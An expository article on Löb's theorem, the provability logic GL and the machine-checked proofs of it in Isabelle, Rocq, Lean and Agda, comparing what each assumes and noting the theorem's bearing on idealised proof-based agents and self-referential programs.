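# Machine-checked proofs of Löb's theorem and provability logic, and what they establish about proof-based agents

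## What does Löb's theorem say, and why is it true?

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. According to the theorem, if a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, then it also proves S. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows in two lines, and a version of Löb's theorem is the characteristic axiom of GL, the modal logic of provability. Computer scientists use a related axiom to reason about recursive programs.

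Researchers have also applied the theorem to idealised agents that choose their actions by searching for proofs. They have used it to show that such agents can cooperate, and that they cannot fully trust successors like themselves. These arguments are short, but they depend on exactly which system proves what. Mistakes about this are easy to miss on paper, so it helps to know which of the arguments a computer has checked, and from what assumptions.

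### Arithmetic about proofs

The usual example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, the successor of a number (S, "plus one"), addition and multiplication. Under the axioms, zero is not a successor, and different numbers have different successors. Other axioms give the rules for computing sums and products. PA also has induction for every formula, meaning that if the formula holds of 0, and holds of S(x) whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. The rules for addition are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). From these, PA proves by induction that 0 + x = x for all x. The first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0, and if 0 + x = x, then the second rule gives 0 + S(x) = S(0 + x) = S(x).

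PA's formulas are about numbers, so PA can express a claim about proofs only if the claim is coded as one about numbers. The lecture notes *Provability Logic* (Church 2022) give each symbol a number and code a string of symbols as a product of prime powers with those numbers as exponents. If the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 2, the formula 0 = 0 has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 gives the formula back. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can be coded in the same way. One proof of 0 = 0 has three lines: the axiom ∀x (x = x), the axiom ∀x (x = x) → 0 = 0, and then 0 = 0 by modus ponens, the rule that derives B from A and A → B. Its code is 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5⁹⁰, where a and b are the codes of the first two lines.

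Whether a number p codes a correct proof of the formula with code n can be checked mechanically, and arithmetic has a formula for every mechanical check. Putting "there is a p such that" in front of the formula for this check gives the provability predicate of PA. The notation □φ, read "φ is provable", stands for this predicate applied to the code of φ. So □(0 = 0) is a sentence about the number 90, the code of 0 = 0, and PA can prove it, refute it or leave it open like any other sentence of arithmetic.

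### The derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three properties of □, the derivability conditions.

- D1: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. PA proves 0 = 0, for example, by the three-line proof above. That its code passes the check is a finite calculation with one particular number, which PA can carry out, so PA proves □(0 = 0).
- D2: PA proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Take a proof of φ → χ, write a proof of φ after it, and add χ as a last line. The result is a proof of χ, and PA can verify that this joining of lists always works.
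- D3: PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is D1 proved inside PA. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. One instance of D3 is □⊥ → □□⊥: if PA is inconsistent, then PA proves that it is.

D3 is the hardest of the three to prove, because the argument inside PA must work for an unspecified proof of φ rather than a specific number. According to *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026), the standard proof uses a stronger fact called formalized Σ₁-completeness. Roughly, PA proves that whenever some number passes a given mechanical check, PA can prove that one does. Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, credits D1 and D2 to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and D3 to Löb.

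The other ingredient is self-reference. The diagonal lemma states that for any property F of sentences that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ F(ψ), where F(ψ) means F applied to the code of ψ. In effect, ψ means "I have property F". To construct ψ, let d be the function that takes the code of a formula B(x) and returns the code of the sentence obtained by replacing x in B with B's own code. Let A(x) be the formula "d(x) has property F", let a be the code of A, and let ψ be A(a). Then ψ is the sentence "d(a) has property F", and d(a) is the code of ψ. Church compares this to a sentence in the style of the philosopher W. V. Quine: "when preceded by its quotation is unprovable" when preceded by its quotation is unprovable.

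A simple example is F = "has an even code". Under the prime-power coding, every formula's code has a factor of 2, so PA proves the sentence "this sentence has an even code" by calculation. With F = "is not provable", the lemma gives Gödel's sentence, which is true because PA does not prove it.

### Henkin's question and Löb's answer

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, whether a formula that expresses its own provability is provable or undecidable in the system. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. Halbach and Visser (2014) reconstruct the exchange in *The Henkin Sentence* and give a simple version of Kreisel's point, due to Henkin. It uses the predicate "x is provable and x ≠ t", where t is the code of the sentence obtained by applying this predicate to t. That sentence implies t ≠ t, so PA refutes it. The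 predicate still picks out exactly the provable sentences, because the one sentence it excludes was not provable anyway.

Henkin did not accept such doctored predicates as expressing provability. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, replaced intuition with five conditions that a provability predicate has to meet. Halbach and Visser need only three of them, D1 to D3, and the doctored predicate fails D2. For every predicate that meets D1 to D3, the answer to Henkin's question is yes. If PA proves η ↔ □η, then it proves □η → η, so by Löb's theorem it proves η. An earlier version of the paper treated only this case. The referee suggested the general theorem, and Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he was the referee.

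**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

PA proves each line in the table below. The arrangement is close to that of Kavanagh, in *A Primer on Provability Logic*.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma, with F = "if provable, then φ" |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | one direction of line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | D1 on line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | D2 and line 3 |
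| 5 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | D2 |
| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 8 | □ψ → □φ | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □φ → φ | the hypothesis of the theorem |
| 10 | □ψ → φ | lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ψ | line 10 and the other direction of line 1 |
| 12 | □ψ | D1 on line 11 |
| 13 | φ | lines 10 and 12 |

Löb ended his paper with a variant of the argument that replaces provability with truth and proves every sentence. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A is true. That is what B asserts, so B is true, and hence so is A. The provability version doesn't prove every sentence because, without a further assumption, it gets only as far as line 8, from □ψ to □φ. The step from □φ to φ must be assumed, as it is in line 9.

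Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses that PA is consistent and is written Con(PA). If PA proves Con(PA), then by Löb's theorem PA proves ⊥. So PA, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this result from ⊥ to every sentence PA does not prove. For example, unless PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, it cannot prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true".

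### The internal theorem and the logic GL

PA can also carry out this argument, so it proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ for every φ. This result is called the internal Löb's theorem. The entry *Löb's theorem* on nLab, a mathematical wiki, explains informally that to show something is provable, it is enough to prove it on the assumption that it is provable.

The internal version follows from the external one. Let B be □(□φ → φ) and C be □φ; the goal is to prove B → C in PA. Suppose □(B → C) and B. By D3, B gives □B, and D2 then gives □C. Since B is □(C → φ), D2 applied to B and □C gives □φ, which is C. PA therefore proves □(B → C) → (B → C). By the external version, applied to the sentence B → C, PA proves B → C.

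Logicians usually call this the "formalized" Löb's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* also credits it to Löb, although his 1955 paper states only the external form. The formalized version first appeared as a principle of modal logic in Timothy Smiley's 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics, which did not deal with arithmetic.

GL, named after Gödel and Löb, is what remains when one drops the arithmetic and keeps the box. Its formulas consist of propositional letters, ⊥, the ordinary connectives and □. Its axioms are

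- all propositional tautologies,
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B),
- □(□A → A) → □A,

and it has two rules: modus ponens, and the rule that from A one may infer □A. The counterpart of D3, □A → □□A, is not on the list because GL proves it from the last axiom, with A ∧ □A in place of A. Translated into arithmetic, with any sentences for the letters and the provability predicate for □, every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA. The axioms turn into D2 and the internal Löb's theorem, and the box rule turns into D1. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL misses nothing that PA proves in this vocabulary.

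The box rule lets us infer □A from A only when A is a theorem, that is, a formula derived without assumptions. It does not justify the implication A → □A, so assuming A, inferring □A and then discharging the assumption is a misuse of the rule. Con(PA) is a counterexample. PA proves Con(PA) → ¬□Con(PA), which is the second incompleteness theorem carried out inside PA. If PA also proved Con(PA) → □Con(PA), it would prove ¬Con(PA), which is false. The implication Con(PA) → □Con(PA) is itself false as a statement about numbers, because PA is consistent but does not prove Con(PA). PA does prove A → □A when A already begins with a box, which is what D3 states.

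### Reflection and stronger theories

The converse schema, □φ → φ, is called the reflection principle and means that whatever the theory proves is true. Every instance holds for PA because PA's theorems are true of the natural numbers, but by Löb's theorem PA proves an instance only if it also proves φ. Many logics of knowledge include the corresponding axiom, "if one knows A, then A is true", but adding □A → A to GL as an axiom while keeping the box rule would make GL inconsistent.

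PA cannot prove its own consistency, but we can add it as an axiom to get a stronger theory, PA+1. Adding the axiom "PA+1 is consistent" to PA+1 gives PA+2, and so on. All these theories are true of the natural numbers, and each proves the consistency of the one before it. None proves its own consistency, because Löb's theorem applies to each theory with its own provability predicate.

Consistency is also weaker than reflection. The new axiom of PA+1 is □⊥ → ⊥, where □ still means provability in PA, but PA+1 does not prove the instance □□⊥ → □⊥. If it did, it would prove ¬□□⊥, which is equivalent to its own consistency. So a theory can prove that PA is consistent without proving, for an arbitrary φ, that φ holds if PA proves it.

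### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle, Agda, HOL4 or HOL Light, that checks proofs written by a person. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of its logic, and "machine-checked" here means accepted in this way. Logicians also call a proof "formalized" when it is carried out inside arithmetic, which is a different property, as O'Connor found in *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*. He proved Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in Coq, which shows that Coq's logic proves the theorem but leaves open whether PA does. A proof of the first theorem inside PA would have led him to the second.

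The program cannot judge whether the definitions mean what the reader takes them to mean, or whether the assumptions are true of anything interesting. This matters a good deal for Löb's theorem because the table above is an abstract proof, meaning that it takes the derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma as given. The textbook *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) uses the word "abstract" in this sense. Such a proof holds of any predicate that meets the conditions. The formula x = x meets them, as Halbach and Visser point out, but nobody would take it to express provability.

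A concrete proof explicitly defines a particular provability predicate and establishes D1, D2, D3 and the diagonal lemma for it. This takes nearly all the work, and expositions on paper tend to skip it. Kavanagh omits the proof of D3. Church proves D1, but his notes have only a reminder to sketch the proofs of D2 and D3. A machine-checked proof of "Löb's theorem" may be of either kind, and Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) report one of each in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*. A reader therefore has to check the hypotheses, and for a concrete proof also the definition of the predicate, before concluding anything about PA.

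Löb's theorem applies when an agent that acts on proofs has to reason about a program that does the same, whether a successor, a rival or itself. To rely on a successor's proofs in the agent's own theory, the agent would need □φ → φ for sentences it has not yet proved, which the theorem rules out. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) treats the same obstacle in logics where □ stands for knowledge. But if a program is built to make φ true once it finds a proof of φ, then □φ → φ can be provable from the program's design, and by Löb's theorem φ is then provable too.

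## Which machine-checked proofs of Löb's theorem cover real arithmetic?

Applying Löb's theorem to an agent that uses PA requires the theorem for PA itself, with an explicitly defined provability predicate that has been proved to satisfy D1 to D3. Only one machine-checked development seems to provide this, a Lean 4 project that proves both the external and the internal theorem. An Isabelle proof gives the external theorem for a theory of finite sets that is as strong as PA. A Rocq proof is about PA but assumes the derivability conditions. D3 is the hard one to prove, and it is the main reason the first machine-checked proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem appeared almost thirty years after that of the first.

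### Why the second incompleteness theorem took longer

Natarajan Shankar checked a proof of the first incompleteness theorem in 1986 with Nqthm, an early theorem prover. O'Connor's Coq proof followed in 2005, and John Harrison described one in HOL Light in a 2009 textbook. None of these proofs includes the second theorem. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (Paulson 2021, originally published in 2015) describes the first machine-checked proof that does, written in Isabelle. Paulson puts Shankar's proof at 20,000 lines, O'Connor's at 47,000 and Harrison's at 4,400, but calls such comparisons almost meaningless because the developments differ so much. Shankar, for example, wrote a LISP interpreter and proved that his theory could represent it, and could then define every coding function as a LISP program. O'Connor spent 1,900 lines on three lemmas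 about substitution.

The first theorem needs less because it concerns actual proofs. It requires a predicate □ such that PA proves φ exactly when PA proves □φ. The sentence □φ is a Σ₁ sentence, meaning it has the form "some number passes this mechanical check". A proof assistant can check an induction, carried out outside PA, showing that PA proves every true Σ₁ sentence, and D1 is a special case of this result.

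Proving D3 requires repeating this argument inside PA, because the proof of φ is unspecified. This means formally deriving many facts that textbooks treat as obvious, such as the fact that substituting a term into ¬A gives the negation of the result of substituting it into A. Paulson's derivation of this one fact takes about 100 lines.

Published pen-and-paper proofs of the second incompleteness theorem were of limited help in formalising it. Gödel labelled his 1931 paper "Part I" because he planned to prove the second theorem in a sequel, which he never published. Paulson started his project after a logician suggested that nobody had ever proved the theorem rigorously. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026), who carried out the Lean project, credit Hilbert and Bernays with a rigorous proof. Paulson nevertheless came to sympathise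 with the logician, because he found substantial gaps and cryptic notation in most published proofs. He guesses that earlier researchers did not know of Świerczkowski's detailed exposition, which he followed.

### What abstract proofs require

An abstract proof avoids this work and shows which theorem depends on which condition. *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant* (Andrei Popescu and Dmitriy Traytel, 2021) takes this approach in Isabelle.

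For example, Popescu and Traytel checked Robert Jeroslow's version of the second theorem at this abstract level. It expresses consistency as "no sentence is both provable and refutable" rather than as ¬□⊥. Let W be a refutability predicate for a theory T, so that whenever T proves ¬σ it also proves Wσ. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence J, meaning "I am refutable", such that T proves J ↔ WJ. Assume that T also proves J → □J, and suppose that T proves its own consistency in Jeroslow's sense. From J, T derives both □J and WJ, which contradicts that consistency statement, so T proves ¬J. But then T proves WJ, and therefore J, so T is inconsistent. The argument doesn't use D2, but it still needs J → □J, which is the same kind of fact as D3.

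Like Henkin's doctored predicate, J. Barkley Rosser's predicate R picks out exactly the right sentences but fails the conditions. R holds of a sentence if it has a proof whose code is smaller than that of any proof of its negation. If T is consistent, it never proves both a sentence and its negation, so R holds of exactly the sentences that T proves. R also meets D1. But whenever T proves ¬σ, it also proves ¬Rσ. Since T proves ¬⊥, it proves ¬R⊥, which states T's consistency in terms of R. Löb's theorem therefore fails for R, so R must violate D2 or D3. Saitou and Noguchi checked this argument in Lean and constructed a concrete predicate of this kind for arithmetic.

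### Paulson's concrete proof

Paulson worked in a theory of the hereditarily finite (HF) sets. These are the finite sets whose elements are finite sets, whose elements are again finite sets, and so on down to the empty set. The language has a constant 0 for the empty set, the membership symbol ∈, and an operation x ◁ y that adds y to x as a new element. The theory has two axioms and an induction schema:

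- z = 0 ↔ ∀x (x ∉ z)
- z = x ◁ y ↔ ∀u (u ∈ z ↔ u ∈ x ∨ u = y)
- if φ(0) holds, and φ(x ◁ y) holds whenever φ(x) and φ(y) do, then φ(x) holds for every x.

HF and PA can each interpret the other, so they are equally strong. Paulson's companion paper for logicians, *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2021), repeats Świerczkowski's claim that HF is better suited than PA to proving the incompleteness theorems. Pairs and sequences are easy to define in HF, and formulas can be coded as nested tuples, so there is no need to develop prime factorisation inside the theory.

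To get D3, Paulson proved a more general statement by induction on how a formula is built. The induction has to cover formulas with free variables, because the sentence ∃x α(x) comes from α(x), which is not a sentence. For a Σ formula α(x), the set-theoretic counterpart of a Σ₁ formula, the general statement is

α(x) → □α(ẋ),

where ẋ stands for a term that denotes x. The PA version is easier to picture. There ẋ is a numeral, so if x is 4, □α(ẋ) means that PA proves α(SSSS0). D3 is the case where α is the sentence □φ, which has no free variables.

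Conjunction is one of the easy cases. The theory proves the tautology α → (β → α ∧ β), so by D1 it proves that this tautology is provable. Applying D2 twice gives □α → (□β → □(α ∧ β)). So if the general statement holds for α and for β, it also holds for α ∧ β.

The base case, x ∈ y → □(ẋ ∈ ẏ), is much harder, because a set can have several names. For example, the set {0, 1}, where 1 is {0}, is named by (0 ◁ 0) ◁ (0 ◁ 0) if 0 is added to the empty set before 1, and by (0 ◁ (0 ◁ 0)) ◁ 0 if 1 is added first. The usual argument assumes that equal objects have the same name, which is true of numerals but false here. Świerczkowski proposed using an ordering to choose one name per set, but left the details incomplete. Paulson instead used a relation that holds between a set and any of its names. He then had to show that HF can prove two names of the same set equal. Equality of sets depends on which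 elements they have, and membership in x ◁ y depends on equality with y, so neither could be proved first. He proved x ∈ y → □(ẋ ∈ ẏ) and x ⊆ y → □(ẋ ⊆ ẏ) together, by induction on the combined size of x and y, in a proof of nearly 340 lines.

The development has nearly 12,400 lines, of which about 4,600 are for the second theorem. More than 2,800 lines establish routine facts about coded sequences and substitution, mostly by single steps inside HF. Paulson estimates that his proof is about twelve times as long as Świerczkowski's text. The work took him about a year alongside his teaching, including four months for the second theorem. He lost some of that time to misunderstanding the source, including weeks on the phrase "constant term". Świerczkowski had meant a variable that stands for the code of a constant, not a term without variables.

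### Löb's theorem on top of Paulson's proof

Once D1, D2 and D3 are available for a concrete predicate, proving Löb's theorem takes little more work. Bailitis and colleagues needed about 100 lines of Isabelle, 60 for the theorem and 40 for lemmas, and used no axioms beyond those of Isabelle's own logic. Bailitis's Isabelle file *Loebs_Theorem* (2024) contains the complete proof, which covers every sentence of HF.

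The lemmas mostly restate Paulson's results in a convenient form. Paulson had proved D2 as a rule: if □(α → β) and □α both follow from some assumptions, so does □β. Bailitis derives the corresponding implication from the tautology α → ((α → β) → β). D3 follows in one line from Paulson's theorem about Σ sentences. The rest follows the steps in the previous section's table, starting from a sentence δ for which HF proves δ ↔ (□δ → α).

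Bailitis's file stops at the external theorem and omits the short derivation of the internal theorem from it. That derivation would also work in HF, since it needs only D2, D3 and the external theorem.

### Church's thesis as a shortcut

Bailitis and colleagues also asked whether a less laborious proof was possible in Rocq. Dominik Kirst and Benjamin Peters had already proved the first incompleteness theorem there without building a provability predicate by hand, and had left the second theorem as future work. Their method depends on Church's thesis, the principle that every function is computable in some fixed model of computation. Rocq's logic is constructive, so this principle can be added as an axiom without contradiction, although it would be false for arbitrary functions in ordinary set theory.

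The version for arithmetic states that for every function f from numbers to numbers there is a formula φ_f(x, y) such that, for every number n,

PA proves ∀y (φ_f(n, y) ↔ y = f(n)),

where n and f(n) inside the formula stand for the corresponding numerals. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem in Coq*, shows how much one can get from this axiom. There is a function in Rocq that lists all the theorems of PA. The axiom provides a formula for that function, and from this one obtains a predicate Prov such that PA proves φ exactly when PA proves Prov(φ). Nobody has to define what a coded proof is.

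The axiom also gives the diagonal lemma. The construction is the one in the previous section, except that the axiom supplies a formula D(x, y) for the function d. A(x) is now ∃y (D(x, y) ∧ F(y)), and ψ is again A(a), where a is the code of A. PA proves that D(a, y) holds exactly when y is the code of ψ, so it proves ψ ↔ F(ψ). The argument works because it uses D only at the number a. The lemma yields Gödel's first theorem and Alfred Tarski's theorem that no arithmetical formula defines arithmetical truth.

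Löb's theorem needs more than this axiom, as Bailitis and colleagues illustrate with the successor function. Suppose the axiom gives a formula φ_S(x, y) for this function. For each number n, PA proves φ_S(n, S(n)), because φ_S(n, y) is provably equivalent to y = S(n). It does not follow that PA proves ∀x φ_S(x, S(x)), because the axiom covers only numerals and x is a variable.

PA may be unable to prove the universal statement. Let φ_S(x, y) be the formula "y = S(x), and x does not code a proof of ⊥ in PA". If PA is consistent, it can prove for each number n that n does not code such a proof, so the formula meets the axiom's requirement. But ∀x φ_S(x, S(x)) implies that no number codes a proof of ⊥, which is Con(PA), and PA does not prove that.

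D2 and D3 both have this universal character. The hypothesis □(φ → χ) means that φ → χ is in the list of theorems, at a position that PA cannot identify with any particular numeral. Because the axiom gives no general facts about the formula that represents the list, PA cannot derive from this and □φ that χ is also in the list. The Rocq proof of Löb's theorem therefore uses Church's thesis for the diagonal lemma but takes the derivability conditions as hypotheses, which makes it an abstract proof even though it is about PA.

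The authors then began to build a concrete predicate. PA has no symbols for lists, so they added symbols such as those for the empty list, length, joining two lists and reading off an entry. They also added a function that returns the code of an implication, and a predicate for the codes of axioms. In this extended theory, a proof is a nonempty list in which every entry is an axiom or follows by modus ponens from two earlier entries. They checked D1 and D2 for this predicate. The proof of D2 was the most intricate in the development and took about 400 of its roughly 2,600 lines.

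They left proving D3 and deciding whether to keep the extended theory as future work. The list symbols make D2 easier to prove, but probably not D3. An induction like Paulson's would have to show inside the theory, for unspecified lists, that the theory can prove every true basic statement involving any of the new symbols.

### Löb's theorem for PA in Lean

Saitou and Noguchi's project starts with an abstract layer and then constructs a provability predicate to use in it. The abstract layer allows two theories, a base theory T₀ and a possibly stronger theory T, with □ expressing provability in T. D1 is then the condition that if T proves σ, T₀ proves □σ. T₀ must also prove D2, D3 and the diagonal lemma. Lean checks that, under these assumptions, the external theorem holds for T and T₀ proves the internal one.

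The base theory of the concrete part is IΣ₁. IΣ₁ has the basic laws of addition, multiplication and order, and induction for Σ₁ formulas only, whereas PA has induction for all formulas. Every theorem of IΣ₁ is a theorem of PA, so D2 and D3 hold in PA once they hold in IΣ₁.

Proving D3 directly would mean working in Lean on derivations in IΣ₁ that are themselves about coded derivations. Saitou and Noguchi considered working with three nested formal systems hardly practical, so they reasoned about models instead. A model of IΣ₁ is any structure with 0, 1, addition, multiplication and an order that satisfies the axioms. By the completeness theorem of first-order logic, which the project also proves in Lean, a theory proves every sentence that holds in all its models. It is therefore enough to show, by ordinary mathematics in Lean, that D3 holds in an arbitrary model V.

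Some models contain elements larger than every numeral. An argument about all elements of V covers those too, so the method can prove the universal statements that Church's thesis does not cover. Induction in V is available only for properties of low complexity, so Saitou and Noguchi must track how each property is defined, which they largely automated. The method also shows that a proof in IΣ₁ exists without constructing it, so it gives no bound on the proof's length, which would matter for an agent with a limited search.

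The next problem is to code formulas and proofs as elements of V. Arithmetic has no symbol for exponentiation, so Saitou and Noguchi first checked a known result that a formula with bounded quantifiers can define exponentiation. They then treated numbers as sets, with x an element of y if the digit for 2ˣ in the binary expansion of y is 1. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it codes the set {0, 2}. This gave them hereditarily finite sets within arithmetic. Paulson had considered using the same numbering to choose one name for each set, but judged that developing it inside HF would be laborious.

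Formulas and proofs are recursive structures, and one general theorem handles all of them. Let Φ be an operation that takes a class C of codes and returns the codes one can build from C in a single step. For formulas, Φ(C) contains the codes of atomic formulas, of conjunctions of two formulas whose codes are in C, and so on. The theorem requires that

- a mechanical check can decide whether x is in Φ(C) when C is a coded finite set,
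- enlarging C never removes anything from Φ(C),
- if x is in Φ(C), it is already in Φ of those members of C that are smaller than x.

Formulas meet the last condition because the code of a formula is larger than the codes of its parts. Under these conditions there is a class that Φ leaves unchanged, membership in it is also mechanically checkable, and one can prove Σ₁ properties of its members by induction on their structure. The theorem gives the class of codes of formulas when applied to formulas, and the proof predicate when applied to proofs. It also gives an explicit defining formula that is the same for every model, which is essential because □ has to be one particular formula of arithmetic.

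With these definitions, Saitou and Noguchi proved that if a Σ₁ sentence σ holds in V, then so does □σ. Since □φ is itself Σ₁, □φ → □□φ holds in every model of IΣ₁, and by completeness IΣ₁ proves it. Using this predicate in the abstract layer gives Löb's theorem in the following form. Let T be a theory that includes IΣ₁ and whose axioms an algorithm can recognise, and let □ mean provability in T.

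- If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.
- IΣ₁ proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

They also checked that PA satisfies the conditions on T, so the theorem holds for PA without further assumptions. The second statement is more general than the previous section's internal theorem because the theory that proves it can be weaker than T. For example, PA proves it for provability in PA+1.

One restriction concerns theories whose axioms a program can list but not necessarily recognise. Saitou and Noguchi use William Craig's standard method to replace such a theory with an equivalent one whose axioms a program can recognise. The second incompleteness theorem they checked for this case is about the consistency of the replacement. To restate it for the original theory, they would have to carry out Craig's method inside arithmetic. This does not affect PA, because a program can recognise its axioms.

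### How the proofs compare

The table lists the proofs by what they assume. It omits Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein's Agda proof of Löb's theorem, which is about programs rather than arithmetic.

| Work | System | Base theory | Assumptions | Lines | D3 | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar | Nqthm | HF | none of D1–D3 | 20,000 | not proved | no |
| O'Connor | Coq | arithmetic | none of D1–D3 for the first theorem | 47,000 | not proved | no |
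| Harrison | HOL Light | arithmetic | none of D1–D3 | 4,400 | not proved | no |
| Popescu and Traytel | Isabelle | any that meets the conditions | abstract conditions on provability | not stated | assumed where needed | not the aim |
| Paulson | Isabelle | HF | none | 12,400 | proved | not included |
| Bailitis and colleagues | Isabelle | HF | none | 100 more than Paulson | proved by Paulson | external |
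| Bailitis and colleagues | Rocq | PA | D1–D3, Church's thesis | 2,600 | assumed | external |
| Saitou and Noguchi | Lean 4 | IΣ₁ and extensions, including PA | none | not stated | proved | external and internal |

Saitou and Noguchi write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first reported full machine-checked proof of the incompleteness theorems entirely within arithmetic. O'Connor and Harrison had both proved the first theorem for arithmetic, so the claim depends on the second. Saitou and Noguchi note that O'Connor's development assumes as axioms several of the facts needed for the second theorem, and that Paulson's proof uses sets. In June 2025, Bailitis and colleagues still described Paulson's proof as the only machine-checked proof of the second theorem. Saitou and Noguchi date the first complete version of their Lean proof to 4 September 2024, nine months earlier, but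 their paper did not appear until September 2026. The package page for their project, *Foundation*, now lists Löb's theorem among its main results.

The mathematical difference between the Lean and Isabelle results is small, because HF and PA interpret each other. A logician can use this fact to transfer Löb's theorem from one theory to the other on paper. A machine-checked transfer would require translating PA's formulas into the language of HF, then proving either that the translated provability predicate still meets D1 to D3 or that it agrees with Paulson's closely enough for his results to apply. Saitou and Noguchi know of no machine-checked treatment of interpretations between theories. They would like one so that they could extend their own theorems from arithmetic to set theory without repeating the coding.

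## What does Löb's theorem mean for programs that contain their own source code?

Arithmetic can refer to proofs only by coding them as numbers, but a programming language can treat □ more directly, with □A as the type of source code for programs of type A. Löb's theorem is then about programs that have access to their own source code. *Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) proves several versions of it in Agda. These proofs avoid the work of proving D3 in arithmetic, because they either build D1 to D3 into the language being studied or assume Löb's theorem itself.

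### Proofs as programs

The Curry-Howard correspondence matches propositions with types and proofs with programs. A type classifies values, as Nat classifies the natural numbers. A proof of A → B corresponds to a function that turns any value of type A into a value of type B, and a proof of A ∧ B corresponds to a pair of values. The contradiction ⊥ corresponds to a type with no values. The language must be total, meaning that every program terminates, because a program that loops forever can have any type, including ⊥.

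Under this correspondence, a value of type □A is the source code of a program of type A. For example, 2 + 3 is a program of type Nat with the value 5. Its source code "2 + 3" is a value of type □Nat, and so is the different source code "5".

Löb's theorem now states that if the language has a function f of type □A → A, it also has a program of type A. The value of this program is f applied to the program's own source code. For example, if f counts the characters in the source code of a program that returns a number, the theorem gives a program that returns its own length. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, a similar result in computability theory, lets a programmer write a program as if it had access to its own source code. *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom* (2017) identifies the type of Kleene's theorem with the characteristic axiom of GL.

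### Why a total language cannot run its own code

A self-interpreter is a program that runs any program written in its own language. *From Self-Interpreters to Normalization by Evaluation* (Boespflug, 2009) quotes Torben Mogensen's definition for the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions: a term E is a self-interpreter if, for every term M, E applied to the representation of M equals M. In a typed language, E must provide a function □A → A for every type A, which is the reflection principle.

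A total language cannot have both a self-interpreter and Löb's theorem. Suppose it had both, and let f take the code of a program that computes a number, run it, and add 1. Löb's theorem gives a program n whose value is f("n"), so n would equal n + 1, which is impossible for a number. Python can have an interpreter written in Python because there n never terminates. The type ⊥ gives a shorter contradiction, since the interpreter provides a function □⊥ → ⊥, and Löb's theorem then gives a program of type ⊥, the type that should have no programs.

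Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg nevertheless built a self-interpreter for Fω, a typed lambda calculus in which every program terminates. *Perspectives for proof unwinding by programming languages techniques* (2016) notes that their earlier self-interpreter was for System U, which is inconsistent as a logic, whereas logicians consider Fω consistent. After talking to Brown, Gross and colleagues concluded that the impossibility argument doesn't apply to his encoding because it has no separate syntax for types. Without that syntax, Löb's theorem would have to take one of two forms. Agda's rules for data types exclude one, and the other, □(A → A) → □A, is inconsistent because the identity function on ⊥ would yield a program of type ⊥. So the impossibility result covers only total languages in which Löb's theorem holds, and Fω with this encoding is not one of them.

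### Quines

A quine is a program that prints its own source code. Gross and colleagues give this one in Python:

```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

The first line stores a template T that contains the placeholder %s. In the second line, repr(T) returns the template in quotation marks, and the % operator replaces the placeholder with this quoted copy. The result is the text of both lines. The diagonal lemma uses the same construction, with the formula A(x) as the template and its code a as the quoted copy.

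If the template describes a type instead of printed text, one can construct a type H that is the same as □H → X. As a proposition, H means "if this sentence is provable, then X". Replacing □ with a function that evaluates the code gives "if this sentence is true, then X", which is the sentence in Löb's paradox. To determine this type, the program must evaluate the code for the same type, so it loops forever. The version with □ doesn't loop because H depends only on its own source code, which a program can handle without running it.

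### What the Agda development assumes and proves

The work began in June 2015 at a workshop on decision theory held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied idealised agents. Gross writes in the *lob* repository that he started the quine-based version at the workshop with Fallenstein's help. The repository also has a separate axiomatic proof. Gross's *Drafts* page still lists the paper as a draft submitted to ICFP 2016, a conference on functional programming.

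Agda is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and Gross and colleagues use it to define small languages. For each type T of a small language, they define an Agda data type Term T, whose values are the syntax trees of programs of type T. Ill-typed programs have no syntax trees. The small language also has its own type □T for the syntax trees of programs of type T.

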